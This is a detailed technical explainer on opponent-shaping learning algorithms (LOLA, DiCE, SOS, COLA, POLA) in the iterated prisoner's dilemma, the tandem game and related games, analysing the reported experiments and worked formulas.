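The following comparison comes from Wolfe and Plotkin's formulas with a sigmoid added, not from an experiment. Both players have q = 0.1, and only p varies. The numbers omit the slope of the player's own sigmoid, which multiplies both effects equally.

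| p | Plain gradient for q | Shaping term for q | η at which they balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.83 | −0.125η | 7 |
| 0.99 | +0.34 | −0.026η | 13 |
| 0.999 | +0.041 | −0.0004η | about 100 |

As p approaches 1, the plain gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, but the shaping term shrinks in proportion to the square of 1 − p. Whatever η the players use, there is thus a level of consistency beyond which the drift towards forgiveness is stronger than the shaping term. (If the players learn from discounted totals, the values of η in the last column are roughly 25 times smaller.)

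Under the plain gradient alone, two identical players starting at p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 would reach q = 0.42 by the time p reached 0.99. Their r would fall to the threshold of one half at p = 0.994. Meanwhile, their share of cooperative moves would rise from 50% to about 99%, so their payoffs would improve throughout, even as r fell.

This analysis predicts that reciprocity erodes, but doesn't by itself predict collapse. With small steps, the drift fades out at r = c/b, as it does for naive learners. It also slows over time because every gradient is small when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so training may end long before r gets near c/b. LOLA's memory-one strategies also have five parameters, rather than the two in this analysis, and play a discounted game.

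The prediction depends heavily on the parameterisation. If the players adjusted their probabilities directly, without a sigmoid, the shaping term would not fade. With p = 1 and q = 0.1, it is about −176η for q, while the plain gradient is zero. The players would learn to punish defection more strictly even though neither was defecting.

### How often LOLA learners found tit-for-tat

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of naive learners and 50 pairs of LOLA learners, first with exact gradients and then with gradients sampled from play. The results describe the players at the end of training:

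| Learners | Gradients | "%TFT" | Mean reward per round (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | exact | 20.8 | −1.98 (0.14) |
| LOLA | exact | 81.0 | −1.06 (0.19) |
| Naive | sampled | 20.0 | −1.98 (0.00) |
| LOLA | sampled | 66.4 | −1.17 (0.34) |

The rewards differ greatly between the rules, but the percentages are harder to interpret. Foerster and colleagues call them the probability of playing tit-for-tat (TFT) but do not explain how they measured it, and naive learners, which nearly always defect, still score 20%.

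The figure is probably the share of situations in which both players follow TFT, averaged over the runs. It can't be the share of runs that ended in TFT, because 81.0% of 50 runs would be 40.5 runs. The naive learners' score supports this reading. Two always-defectors both follow TFT in only one of the five situations, or 20%, which is the one after mutual defection. In the other four, TFT requires at least one of them to cooperate.

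The naive learners' results with exact gradients fit this reading well. The table's mean of −1.98 and standard deviation of 0.14 are what we would get if 49 pairs always defected and one pair cooperated. Its TFT percentage of 20.8 is what we would get if the cooperating pair also matched TFT in three of the five situations.

On this reading, the 81% for LOLA doesn't mean that 19% of the pairs failed to cooperate. Because no pair can average better than −1, a mean of −1.06 implies that at most about three of the 50 pairs ended in permanent defection. Two pairs at −2 and 48 at −1.02 would reproduce both the mean and the standard deviation, and the 48 cooperating pairs would have matched TFT in about 4.2 of the five situations. With sampled gradients, seven pairs at −2 and 43 at −1.03 would fit, and the cooperating pairs would have matched TFT in about 3.7 situations.

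These are only illustrations, since other combinations also fit. A pair that cooperates nearly all the time must cooperate after mutual cooperation, as TFT does, and most such pairs will also open with cooperation. The mismatches with TFT must therefore be mainly in the three situations that follow a defection by either player, where a player shows whether it punishes. Some pairs with good payoffs may thus have been more forgiving than TFT or punished in a different pattern.

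Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in matching pennies, a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probability. With exact gradients, LOLA learners scored 98.8% on the corresponding measure, compared with 0% for naive learners. With sampled gradients, the scores were 93.2% and 13.2%. Players can't cooperate in this game, so LOLA's success in the IPD can't come from a general bias towards cooperating.

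### LOLA against other learning rules

A player might do better still by anticipating that its opponent uses LOLA. Foerster and colleagues tested this with second-order LOLA, which replaces the assumed naive step in the derivation with a LOLA step. The resulting update contains third derivatives, which are too noisy to estimate well from sampled games, so this comparison used exact gradients. In each cell, the row player's reward per round comes first:

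| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

A naive learner gets a higher reward by switching to LOLA, whichever opponent in the table it faces. Its reward rises from −1.99 to −1.28 against another naive learner and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA learner. Switching from LOLA to second-order LOLA lowers a player's reward from −1.04 to −1.17 against a LOLA opponent and from −1.28 to −1.46 against a naive one.

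Foerster and colleagues take this as a sign that two players who both use LOLA are in a stable equilibrium among local, gradient-based learning rules. The evidence is suggestive but narrow, since it covers only three rules and the table has no entry for two second-order learners. It is also a little surprising that predicting the other player's learning more accurately evidently does not guarantee more cooperation. A second-order learner facing a LOLA learner models its opponent correctly, while the LOLA learner does not, yet the pair does worse than two LOLA learners, who both model each other incorrectly.

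LOLA with exact gradients also played in a round-robin tournament with several multi-agent learning algorithms from the literature, which used the settings their inventors had published. Each pairing played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA earned the highest average reward in the IPD and came near the middle in matching pennies. Its exact gradients required full knowledge of the opponent's policy, an advantage that most algorithms lack in practice. The ranking also depends on which algorithms took part, and we can't tell from an average over opponents which of them LOLA established cooperation with.

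### The coin game

Computing exact gradients is infeasible in the coin game. A red player and a blue player move around a grid where red and blue coins appear one at a time. A player gets one point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. If both players pick up every coin they can, each scores zero on average. Each policy was a recurrent neural network, which retains information from earlier moves, with 32 hidden units and two convolutional layers to process the grid.

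Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA learners picked up were their own colour. If a share f of the coins goes to the player of the matching colour, the game's payoffs give the two players a combined 2f − 1 points per coin. That is 0 for indiscriminate collecting, 0.6 at 80% and 1 for full cooperation.

In these runs each learner could read the other's network weights. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version in which each learner inferred them by finding the weights that made the other player's observed moves most probable. In that version, only about 60% of the coins that learners picked up were their own colour, which works out to an average of 0.2 points per coin. Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so the inferred weights can differ a lot from the real ones, which makes the predicted learning step less accurate.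 OpenAI's announcement lists instability in this version among LOLA's drawbacks.

The coin-game figures are weaker evidence about reciprocity than the IPD results, because a player who leaves the other's coins alone whatever the other does would score just as well as one who retaliates. The figures themselves are also in some doubt, because the game's code later turned out to contain a bug.

### Estimating the same gradients with DiCE

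Estimating the shaping term from sampled games is difficult because it contains a second derivative. For ordinary gradients, programs use a shortcut: they differentiate a formula whose derivative is the gradient estimate, with the sampled rewards inserted as fixed numbers. Differentiating this formula a second time gives wrong answers because it treats the rewards as independent of the policies. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar et al., 2018) gives an example with one random yes-or-no event in which the true second derivative is −4 and the shortcut gives −2.

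The original LOLA avoided this error with a formula that its inventors had worked out by hand. DiCE makes the hand derivation unnecessary. It multiplies each reward by the factor

exp(τ − ⊥(τ))

where τ is the sum of the log-probabilities of all moves up to that reward, and ⊥(τ) is the same number treated as a constant. The exponent is always zero, so the factor is always 1 and doesn't change the reward. But its derivative contains the derivative of τ, which records how the policies influenced the moves. The factor reappears each time the program differentiates, so second and higher derivatives also come out right. With 100,000 sampled games, the estimated second derivatives in the IPD had a correlation of 0.97 with the exact ones.

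LOLA-DiCE uses this to follow the opponent's learning without the first-order expansion. The learner copies the opponent's policy, plays a batch of games against the copy and updates the copy by one naive step. It can repeat the games and the update any number of times. It then plays against the updated copy and differentiates its own return through the whole chain of updates. This version includes the anticipation term.

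Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues compared LOLA-DiCE with the original LOLA in IPD games of 150 rounds, with η = 1, δ = 0.3 and batches of 64 games, where the original paper had used about 4,000. LOLA-DiCE learners reached high joint rewards in five runs, while the original LOLA did not learn stably at this batch size. Sampling noise alone can therefore keep LOLA learners from cooperating, even under a rule that works with larger batches. LOLA-DiCE changed the estimator, the terms of the update and, in some runs, the number of look-ahead steps, so the comparison doesn't show which change made the difference.

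The number of look-ahead steps also affects whether the learners cooperate or extort. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports LOLA-DiCE runs with exact gradients and 64 seeds, in which the learners cooperated with few look-ahead steps but learned extortion with many. An extortion strategy makes it worthwhile for a naive learner to cooperate but keeps most of the benefit for the extortioner.

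The paper explains this by what each learner simulates. The simulated opponent learns naively, but it starts from the real opponent's parameters, and the real opponent is also a LOLA learner. After a few simulated steps, it still plays much like the real opponent, which is also trying to extort. Extortion earns little against another extortioner, which pushes both players towards cooperation. After many steps, the simulated opponent has given in to extortion, so only the incentive to extort remains. This explanation fits the original LOLA's small shaping steps, and it implies that LOLA cooperates partly because it doesn't simulate many steps of its opponent's learning.

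### What happens after cooperation begins

Foerster and colleagues' percentages and rewards are from the end of training, so they don't show whether the few LOLA pairs that probably ended in defection had cooperated earlier. The final strategies show that most of the cooperating pairs still punished defection, but not whether r was stable or slowly falling. The later tabular experiments add more runs, but their average curves have the same limitation. Letcher and colleagues plotted losses averaged over 300 runs, and the DiCE comparison averaged rewards over five.

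With five parameters per player, this would be simple to test directly. A researcher could continue exact-gradient training for many times as long as it takes to reach cooperation, recording each player's response to defection throughout. If the analysis of the squared slope is right, q should keep rising slowly while rewards stay near −1, and the effect should be weaker with a larger η. If r instead settles well above c/b, something in the full five-parameter game must be keeping it there.

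The closest evidence from long LOLA runs comes from a different game and is less encouraging. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) trained LOLA learners for up to 30,000 steps in a one-shot dilemma in which players receive information about how similar their policies are. Learning was often highly unstable, even in runs that ended in partial cooperation. In one comparatively successful run, with η = 0.003 and δ = 0.01, both players did much worse for part of the training than if they had always defected. According to the paper, it is unclear what would have happened after step 30,000. These policies were not the five-number tables used in the original experiment, so the instability may not carry over to it, but in these runs a good result at the last step did not mean that learning had settled.

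## The tandem game: why LOLA can leave a good outcome (SOS and COLA)

Naive learners stay at a point where neither can do better by changing its own strategy alone, because both of their gradients are zero. LOLA learners may leave such a point, and Letcher and colleagues constructed a small game, the tandem game, in which leaving makes both of them worse off. The game has no repeated rounds, so reciprocity can't arise, but each player has only one adjustable number, so we can work out LOLA's learning by hand.

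### Two riders facing opposite ways

Two riders sit on a tandem bicycle, facing in opposite directions. One pedals with force x and the other with force y, and a negative number means pedalling backwards. The tandem moves smoothly if the forces cancel out, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. The riders' losses, which they try to make as small as possible, are

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

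With s = x + y, the gradient of each rider's loss with respect to its own force is 2(s − 1), so both gradients are zero whenever s = 1. All these points are stable fixed points, the counterpart of local minima when there are several losses. At a stable fixed point, every player's own gradient is zero and the matrix H of the derivatives of those gradients is positive semi-definite, meaning uᵀHu ≥ 0 for every direction u. In the tandem game every entry of H is 2, so uᵀHu = 2(u₁ + u₂)², which is never negative.

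Naive riders converge to s = 1, and with δ = 0.1 each step removes 40% of the remaining distance. They always take equal steps, so x − y never changes. If they start with equal forces, they end at x = y = 1/2, where each has a loss of 0. If they start with unequal forces, one rider's loss ends above 0 and the other's ends equally far below.

Letcher and colleagues' version of LOLA includes the anticipation term and uses the same number for δ and η. Each LOLA rider follows the gradient

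2(s − 1) − 4η(s − 1) − 4ηs

where the first part is the plain gradient, the second the anticipation term and the third the shaping term. The sum is zero at

s = (1 − 2η) / (1 − 4η)

With η = 0.1, s = 0.8/0.6 = 4/3. The riders' average loss is then s² − s = 16/9 − 12/9 = 4/9 instead of 0. Since x − y stays the same, each rider ends up exactly 4/9 worse off than if both had learned naively from the same start. Letcher and colleagues ran the game 300 times from random starting points and found an average loss of 4/9, as predicted.

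*Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reran the game and found a loss of about 1.3 for each LOLA rider, the value the formula gives for η = 0.15. The harm grows quickly with η. At η = 1/4 there is no resting point, and above 1/4 the riders move away from the point the formula gives.

### Each rider expects the other to give way

At s = 1, the first rider can't reduce its loss by changing x alone, but it would benefit if y fell, and it assumes it can make that happen. Raising x slightly changes the other rider's gradient, so a naive rider's next y would be lower by 2η times the increase in x. Each unit of reduction in y lowers L₁ by 2, so pedalling harder appears to lower L₁ by 4η per unit of x, with no offsetting increase. The other rider makes the same calculation, so both pedal harder and the tandem settles at a point that is worse for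 both. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

The same can happen in other games. At an equilibrium, each player's loss is flat with respect to its own parameters, but it may not be flat with respect to the other player's. The shaping term depends on this second slope, so it can be non-zero at an equilibrium, and LOLA then moves away from it.

The expectation is correct against a naive rider, but not when both riders use LOLA. When a LOLA rider meets a naive one with δ = η = 0.1, the formulas give s = 1.125. The LOLA rider then pedals harder at every step and the naive rider eases off by the same amount, so s stays fixed while the LOLA rider's loss falls without limit.

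Both players can gain by leaving an equilibrium. *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, 2018) gives an example with losses xy − y and −xy + x, where the only equilibrium is x = y = 0 and both losses are 0. Solving LOLA's equations for η = 0.1 gives a resting point with losses of about −0.12 and −0.07.

The riders could do better than the stable fixed points of the tandem game too. Qiao and colleagues point out that if each rider minimised the sum of both losses, they would settle at s = 1/2, with a loss of −1/4 each when they pedal equally hard. So s = 1 resembles mutual defection in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and LOLA moves the riders further from the cooperative outcome. Always-defect is also an equilibrium in the IPD, and LOLA is useful there because it can leave that equilibrium. A rule that never left an equilibrium would lose this advantage.

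### LookAhead and SOS

The simplest remedy is to drop the shaping term, which leaves LookAhead, a rule Zhang and Lesser proposed in 2010. A LookAhead player predicts the other's next step but treats it as already decided. This is more accurate than LOLA's assumption, because the other player can't respond to a change in parameters until the following step. The anticipation term contains the other player's gradient, so it is zero at every equilibrium. In the tandem game, LookAhead's gradient is 2(s − 1)(1 − 2η), which is zero at s = 1. But LookAhead players mostly defect in the IPD.

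Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which Letcher and colleagues designed to combine the strengths of both rules, multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1 and recalculates p at each step. Write ξ for the plain gradients of both players joined into one list, ξ₀ for LookAhead's version of that list and −ηχ for the shaping terms. If the shaping terms and ξ₀ point in broadly the same direction, p can stay at 1. If they conflict, p can be at most

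a‖ξ₀‖² / |⟨ηχ, ξ₀⟩|

where a is a constant between 0 and 1, the bars ‖ ‖ stand for length and the angle brackets for the inner product. This limit ensures that the shaping terms cancel no more than a share a of LookAhead's progress. A further limit applies near equilibria: once ‖ξ‖ falls below a second constant b, p can be at most ‖ξ‖². The shaping terms therefore fade out as the plain gradients approach zero.

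At LOLA's resting point of s = 4/3, with η = 0.1, LookAhead's gradient is 0.53 for each rider and the shaping term is −0.53, so they cancel and s stays at 4/3. SOS with a = 0.5 halves the shaping term, leaving a gradient of 0.27 that moves s back towards 1. Letcher and colleagues confirmed that SOS riders who start at LOLA's resting points leave them. SOS reached s = 1 in all 300 of their runs.

They also prove three results about SOS, all for sufficiently small rates. Players who start close enough to a stable fixed point converge to it. If the players converge at all, they converge to a point where both plain gradients are zero. Players who start at a random point near a strict saddle, which is a fixed point that is unstable in at least one direction, almost never converge to it.

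SOS still does well in the IPD. Over 300 runs with δ = η = 1, a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, SOS players mostly learned tit-for-tat (TFT) and got almost the same payoffs as LOLA players. Two other stable methods mostly ended in defection, as did LookAhead. Qiao and colleagues later found that LOLA and SOS both had an average loss of 1.00 over 100 runs, which is the loss from mutual cooperation.

The IPD results therefore show no advantage of SOS over LOLA. Letcher and colleagues did notice one in an experiment with a generative adversarial network, where one neural network produces samples and another tries to tell them from real data. LOLA often moved away from the correct solution after 8,000 to 10,000 steps, while SOS stayed there. LOLA thus lost a good outcome after reaching it, but not in a game about cooperation.

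### Does the guarantee cover tit-for-tat?

The answer is probably no, though the argument here, which is based on the convergence theorem's conditions, is not a published result. The theorem requires H to be invertible at the stable fixed point, so moving the players in any direction from that point must change at least one of the gradients.

Exact TFT requires probabilities of 0 and 1, which a sigmoid gives only at infinite parameters, so the players can never reach it. As they approach it, they cooperate nearly all the time and almost never encounter the three situations that follow a defection, so changing their responses to those situations has almost no effect on their payoffs. The parameters for the opening move and for the response to mutual cooperation matter more, but they are on the flat part of the sigmoid. All entries of H therefore shrink towards zero, and H approaches a matrix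 that is not invertible.

H is not invertible in the tandem game, because raising x and lowering y by the same amount leaves both gradients unchanged, but SOS still works well there. In the IPD, however, the flat directions include the responses to defection, which determine the degree of reciprocity r. A pair of learners could converge to nearly perfect payoffs with r close to 1 or close to 0.

SOS even weakens the shaping term in the region where reciprocity needs support. Suppose two reactive players cooperate after 99.9% of cooperative moves and 10% of defections, with sigmoid policies and payoffs measured per round. Their combined gradient has length about 0.008, so p, the weight on the shaping term, is at most about 0.00006. The shaping term almost disappears, and the drift towards forgiveness continues. With discounted total payoffs, this happens at a somewhat higher level of cooperation.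 The difference from LOLA is probably small, since its shaping term is already weak for such players.

The same rule can also keep players at always-defect, where gradients are small too. Letcher and colleagues set b to only 0.1 in the IPD to avoid poor stable fixed points. They also used rates of 1 there, and nothing shows that this is small enough for the theorems to apply.

It is also unclear whether arrogance harms cooperation in the IPD. Near TFT, the shaping term supports reciprocity, whereas in the tandem game it pushes both riders towards a worse outcome. LOLA can leave a stable fixed point in the tandem game, but collapses in the IPD may have a different cause.

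### Was the mistaken view of the opponent to blame?

LOLA's behaviour works well against a naive rider, so a plausible cause of its arrogance was the inconsistency that arises when two LOLA learners meet and each assumes the other is naive. Letcher named this as one cause and gave another: each learner assumes that the other will respond to its change immediately, although the response can come only one step later.

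Second-order LOLA is an attempt to correct the first mistake. Letcher tested it in an early version of the tandem game, with losses (x + y)²/2 − 10x and (x + y)²/2 − 10y. With η = 0.05, two LOLA players each lost about 3 and two second-order LOLA players each lost about 2.4, compared with 0 at the symmetric equilibrium. The second-order players still modelled each other incorrectly, because each treated the other as an ordinary LOLA player.

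In *COLA*, Timon Willi, Letcher and two co-authors examined what happens when this error disappears completely. They first considered higher-order LOLA (HOLA), which continues the chain of assumptions. A naive learner has order 0, LOLA has order 1, and a learner of order n + 1 assumes that its opponent has order n:

update of order n + 1 for player 1 = −η × gradient with respect to θ₁ of L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + player 2's update of order n)

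If the updates and their derivatives converge as the order n grows, the limit is consistent, meaning that each player's update is the right response to the update the other player actually makes. But the updates may not converge. In the tandem game with η = 1 and s = 1, a naive rider doesn't change its force, a LOLA rider increases its force by 4, and riders of order 2 and 3 increase theirs by 12 and 28.

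The formulas imply that the updates settle only if η is below 3/8, and the measurements in *COLA* are consistent with this. At η = 0.3, the squared mismatch between assumed and actual updates fell from 2.61 for LOLA to 0.66 for order 6, while at η = 1 it rose from 128 to 131,072.

### Learning a consistent pair of updates

Consistent LOLA (COLA) looks for consistent updates without going through the orders one by one. Two neural networks each take both players' parameters as input and propose an update for one player, f₁ or f₂. For a consistent pair,

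f₁ = −η × gradient with respect to θ₁ of L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)

holds for every pair of parameters, as does the mirror-image equation for f₂. The gradient takes into account that f₂ itself depends on θ₁, so each player still considers its influence on the other.

During training, the program draws random pairs of parameters, measures how far the two sides of each equation differ and adjusts the networks to reduce the difference. In games with probabilities, it draws each parameter between −7 and 7, which covers nearly all probabilities from 0 to 1. The networks then stay fixed, and the players use the updates they provide to learn the game. The method requires only second derivatives, while each additional order of HOLA requires a higher order of derivative.

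### Consistent players still leave the equilibrium

*COLA* proves that consistency doesn't solve the problem. In the tandem game with η = 1, one consistent pair is f₁ = f₂ = −2(s + 1). The game's stable fixed points form the line s = 1, where both updates equal −4, so the riders leave all of them. For any η, no consistent pair of linear updates preserves more than one stable fixed point.

We can use the equations to see why. Two consistent riders come to rest only if

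s(1 + a) = 1

where a is the change in one rider's update per unit of change in the other's force. If neither responded to the other, a would be 0 and s would be 1. But in the linear solution that HOLA approaches at low rates, a is negative, because each rider gives way somewhat when the other pedals harder. Each correctly predicts how the other's update depends on its own force, and s ends up above 1 for that very reason.

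Solving these equations gives an average loss of exactly 2η. At η = 0.1 this is 0.2, less than half of LOLA's 0.44. At η = 0.01, consistent riders lose 0.0200 and LOLA riders lose 0.0213. LOLA's mistaken view of the opponent therefore adds to the harm at higher rates but accounts for almost none of it at low ones.

The first-order expansion in LOLA's derivation is not the main cause in this game either. For η = 0.1, s settles at 1.33 with the expansion and at 1.31 if a rider differentiates its exact loss after the assumed step. The expansion matters more in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and both suffer a large loss if neither swerves. In *COLA*'s experiments with high look-ahead rates, LOLA and SOS with the expansion crashed, while exact LOLA swerved.

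Consistent players still assume an immediate response, since each treats the other's current update as something it can influence with its own current change. LookAhead players don't make this assumption, and they preserve the stable fixed points but fail to find TFT. So the assumption that leads to arrogance in the tandem game also seems to enable LOLA to reach cooperation in the IPD.

This can't be the full explanation, though. Letcher also considered players who predict a LOLA step by the opponent but treat it as already decided. They leave the equilibrium too, but this improves their outcome in the tandem game. Each expects the other to pedal too hard and holds back, which gives an average loss of about −0.04 at η = 0.1.

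### Which look-ahead rates work

COLA has a clearer advantage in convergence. In the Hamiltonian game, where the losses are xy and −xy, LOLA and SOS diverge when η is above 1 unless they start at the equilibrium. *COLA* proves that the linear consistent updates converge to the equilibrium for every η, and faster when η is larger. In the matching pennies experiments at η = 10, COLA converged, while LOLA and SOS mostly did not.

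The next table compares the methods with δ = η. The tandem game columns come from the formulas, and the last column gives experimental results.

| Method | Rates at which tandem riders settle | Average tandem loss at η = 0.1 | IPD at η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | below 0.25 | 0.44 | mostly TFT |
| LookAhead | below 0.5 | 0 | mostly defection |
| SOS | below 0.5 | 0 | mostly TFT |
| HOLA of very high order | below 0.375 | 0.2 | diverges |
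| COLA (linear solution) | any | 0.2 | high payoffs, roughly TFT |
| Competitive gradient descent | any | 0 | defection |

The experiments in *COLA* agree with the tandem column in the cases they cover. At η = 1, LOLA, SOS and HOLA of order 8 diverged, while COLA and competitive gradient descent converged. But converging at such a high rate helps COLA riders little, because their average loss is 2η, which is then 2.

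Schäfer and Anandkumar described their method, competitive gradient descent, as equivalent to LOLA at first order and to HOLA at higher orders. *COLA* shows that it instead corresponds to LookAhead and higher-order LookAhead. Competitive gradient descent therefore has no shaping term, which fits its failure to cooperate in the IPD.

COLA's results in the IPD are a weak test of consistency because the trained networks were not very consistent there. At η = 0.03, their mismatch was 0.16, much larger than LOLA's 0.002. At η = 1, it was 1.06, compared with 381 for HOLA of order 4. COLA players still came close to the best possible total payoff at η = 1, with a noisier strategy than the tit-for-tat that LOLA found.

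At η = 0.03, every method ended in defection, including LOLA. The rate may have been too low for LOLA to work. The earlier threshold of η = 4, for reactive players with sigmoid policies who start out cooperating with probability 1/2, falls to about 0.16 when payoffs are discounted totals. LOLA failed at a rate below this threshold and succeeded at one above it.

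## Neural-network policies: the same behaviour, a different update (POLA)

In the IPD experiments so far, each LOLA learner stored its strategy in a table of five numbers. Larger games require neural networks, and Zhao and colleagues found that LOLA becomes much less reliable with a network, even in the IPD. They gave two networks of the same design different weights that produced the same strategy. After one LOLA update, the two networks' strategies differed widely. A LOLA learner's next strategy therefore depends on how the program stores the current one.

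### Why gradients depend on the parameters

Suppose a program stores x = θ/2 instead of the sigmoid parameter θ. Raising x by 1 raises θ by 2, so the gradient for x is twice the gradient for θ, and a step with the same δ moves θ four times as far. Dividing δ by four would undo the difference here, but if a policy has several parameters, storing them differently can also change the direction of the step.

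Zhao and colleagues showed this with a table of five entries. Let φ stand for the five numbers that enter the sigmoid, one for each situation. An ordinary table stores φ itself. Their altered table stores five other numbers θ, from which the program calculates

φ(CD) = θ(CD)

φ(s) = θ(s) − 2θ(CD) for each of the other four situations s

Every φ corresponds to exactly one θ, so the altered table can hold the same strategies as the ordinary one. In linear algebra this is a change of basis. But the parameter θ(CD) now affects all five situations. Write g for the gradient with respect to φ and S for the sum of its entries in the four situations other than CD. A gradient step on θ then changes φ as follows:

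change in φ(CD) = δ(g(CD) − 2S)

change in φ(s) = δ(g(s) − 2g(CD) + 4S)

If all five entries of g are −1, a naive learner with an ordinary table becomes less cooperative by δ in every situation. With the altered table, φ(CD) rises by 7δ and the other four numbers fall by 15δ. A small step of this kind still raises the payoff, because the gains in four situations outweigh the loss in the fifth.

LOLA learners with the altered table ended up with almost exactly this pattern. At most of the payoffs that Zhao and colleagues tried, the learners cooperated with a probability of about 0.96 after CD and 0.00 in every other situation. Two such players defect from the first round and never reach CD, so they play like two always-defectors. The calculation covers only the plain gradient. The shaping term also depends on the other player's basis, because it contains derivatives with respect to both players'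 parameters.

For a network, the change in φ is roughly δJJᵀg, where the entries of the matrix J are how much each weight affects each of the five numbers. Two sets of weights can produce the same φ but have very different J, which is why the two networks above moved apart.

### Tables and networks in the same game

Zhao and colleagues trained 20 pairs in each setting to compare parameterisations, using exact gradients and strategies that remembered one round. All players initially cooperated about half the time. The payoffs depended on a cooperation factor f. Each player received f/2 for every player who cooperated, including itself, and lost 1 if it cooperated.

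Cooperating thus lowers a player's own payoff by 1 − f/2 and raises the other player's by f/2, so c/b = (2 − f)/f. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when f is between 1 and 2, and f = 4/3 (written as 1.33 below) gives LOLA's original game on a smaller scale. The POLA paper counted the pairs that had found tit-for-tat (TFT) using the lenient test described earlier, which checks rewards and responses to defection.

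With an ordinary table and tuned step sizes, LOLA found TFT in every run at every f above 1. Its average cooperation probabilities matched TFT to two decimal places. With a network, the averages over 20 runs and both players were:

| f | c/b | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
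| 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.15 |

An average of 0.41 could come from a minority of players who nearly always returned cooperation and a majority who never did. But at f = 1.1 and 1.25, the averages are so low that almost every player must have defected.

These are the best results Zhao and colleagues found while tuning δ and η separately for each setting, so a single badly chosen step size is an unlikely cause. They raised or lowered the rates until the results stopped improving, which could still miss a good combination. Their version of LOLA also differentiated the exact loss after the assumed step instead of using the first-order expansion, and in their experience this worked better than the original.

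The tuning also shows that LOLA's perfect record with tables depends partly on the first steps pointing in a favourable direction. From a start near coin toss and with a large enough η, the update always pointed towards cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection. A large δ could then take the players most of the way to TFT, where they would tend to stay because gradients are tiny when the probabilities are close to 0 and 1. The favourable direction is a feature of the ordinary table, and with a network or the altered table, large steps no longer led to TFT.

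### Do low values of f simply demand more reciprocity?

The network learners did better as f rose, possibly because the threshold for reciprocity fell. This explanation is not from the paper. The players start with a degree of reciprocity r near 0, and their plain gradients push them towards defection until r passes c/b, which falls from 0.82 at f = 1.1 to 0.25 at f = 1.6.

The shaping term also needs a higher look-ahead rate, η, at low f. For reactive players who start out cooperating with probability 1/2 and adjust their probabilities directly, p (the probability of returning cooperation) rises in the first step only if η is above c/b². This threshold is 1.49 at f = 1.1, 0.75 at f = 1.33 and 0.31 at f = 1.6. Using a sigmoid multiplies all three thresholds by 16, so the one at the lowest f is still nearly five times the one at the highest.

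This can't be the whole explanation, since tabular LOLA had the same thresholds and succeeded at f = 1.1. LOLA with the altered table failed even at f = 1.6, where the threshold is lowest. A high threshold seems to leave less room for error, and a network's updates may then be too imprecise because each weight affects several situations at once. That would explain why results improve as f increases, but the parameterisation would still be the cause of the failures.

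The altered table's averages at f = 1.6 are a further hint of how much the basis matters. Players cooperated with a probability of 0.87 after CD and 0.10 in the other four situations. We would get roughly these averages if nine players in ten had learned the usual pattern of cooperating only after CD and one in ten had learned its exact opposite, neither of which is TFT.

### Penalising changes in behaviour

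Zhao and colleagues designed proximal LOLA (POLA) to remove this dependence on parameters. They began with another way to describe a gradient step. Moving from θ to θ + δg is the same as choosing the point x that maximises

V(θ) + g·(x − θ) − ‖x − θ‖²/(2δ)

The first two terms are a linear approximation of the payoff near θ, and the last penalizes moving far from θ. The penalty measures distance between parameters, so the best x depends on how the program stores the strategy. A proximal update keeps the penalty but uses the actual payoff instead of the approximation. POLA also replaces the distance between parameters with a measure D of how differently the old and new strategies behave.

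A player who uses the ideal version of POLA chooses the x that maximises

V₁(x, y(x)) − β_out D(θ₁, x)

where y(x) is the other player's assumed response, which is the y that maximises

V₂(x, y) − β_in D(θ₂, y)

The constants β_out and β_in set the sizes of the two penalties. A larger β_out keeps the player closer to its current strategy, much as a smaller δ would, and a larger β_in acts much like a smaller η. Because y(x) depends on x, the player still accounts for its influence on the other's learning. For D, Zhao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over situations.

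Zhao and colleagues prove that ideal POLA is invariant to parameterisation, meaning that if two sets of parameters give the same strategy, the updated strategies are also the same. This follows because the payoffs and penalties depend on the parameters only through the strategies they produce. The proof assumes that each maximisation has a single solution. The assumption fails for neural networks, since many sets of weights give the same behaviour, but they expect no difficulty in practice because their programs only approximate the maximum.

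LOLA is the special case in which both players use straight-line approximations and penalise distance between parameters. According to Zhao and colleagues, neither Letcher and colleagues' SOS updates nor the consistent updates in *COLA* are invariant.

Invariance alone does not produce cooperation. A naive learner with a proximal update would also be invariant, but the theorem does not guarantee that it would cooperate. At best, POLA achieves with a network what the same update would achieve with a tabular policy.

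### How closely the practical versions approach invariance

The ideal update is usually too hard to compute. Outer POLA, the version for exact gradients, solves the first maximisation by taking many small steps but assumes that the other player takes one ordinary gradient step. It therefore still depends on the other player's parameters. In the 20-run experiment, it gave these average probabilities:

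| f | Policy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | table | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 1.1 | network | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| 1.1 | altered table | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
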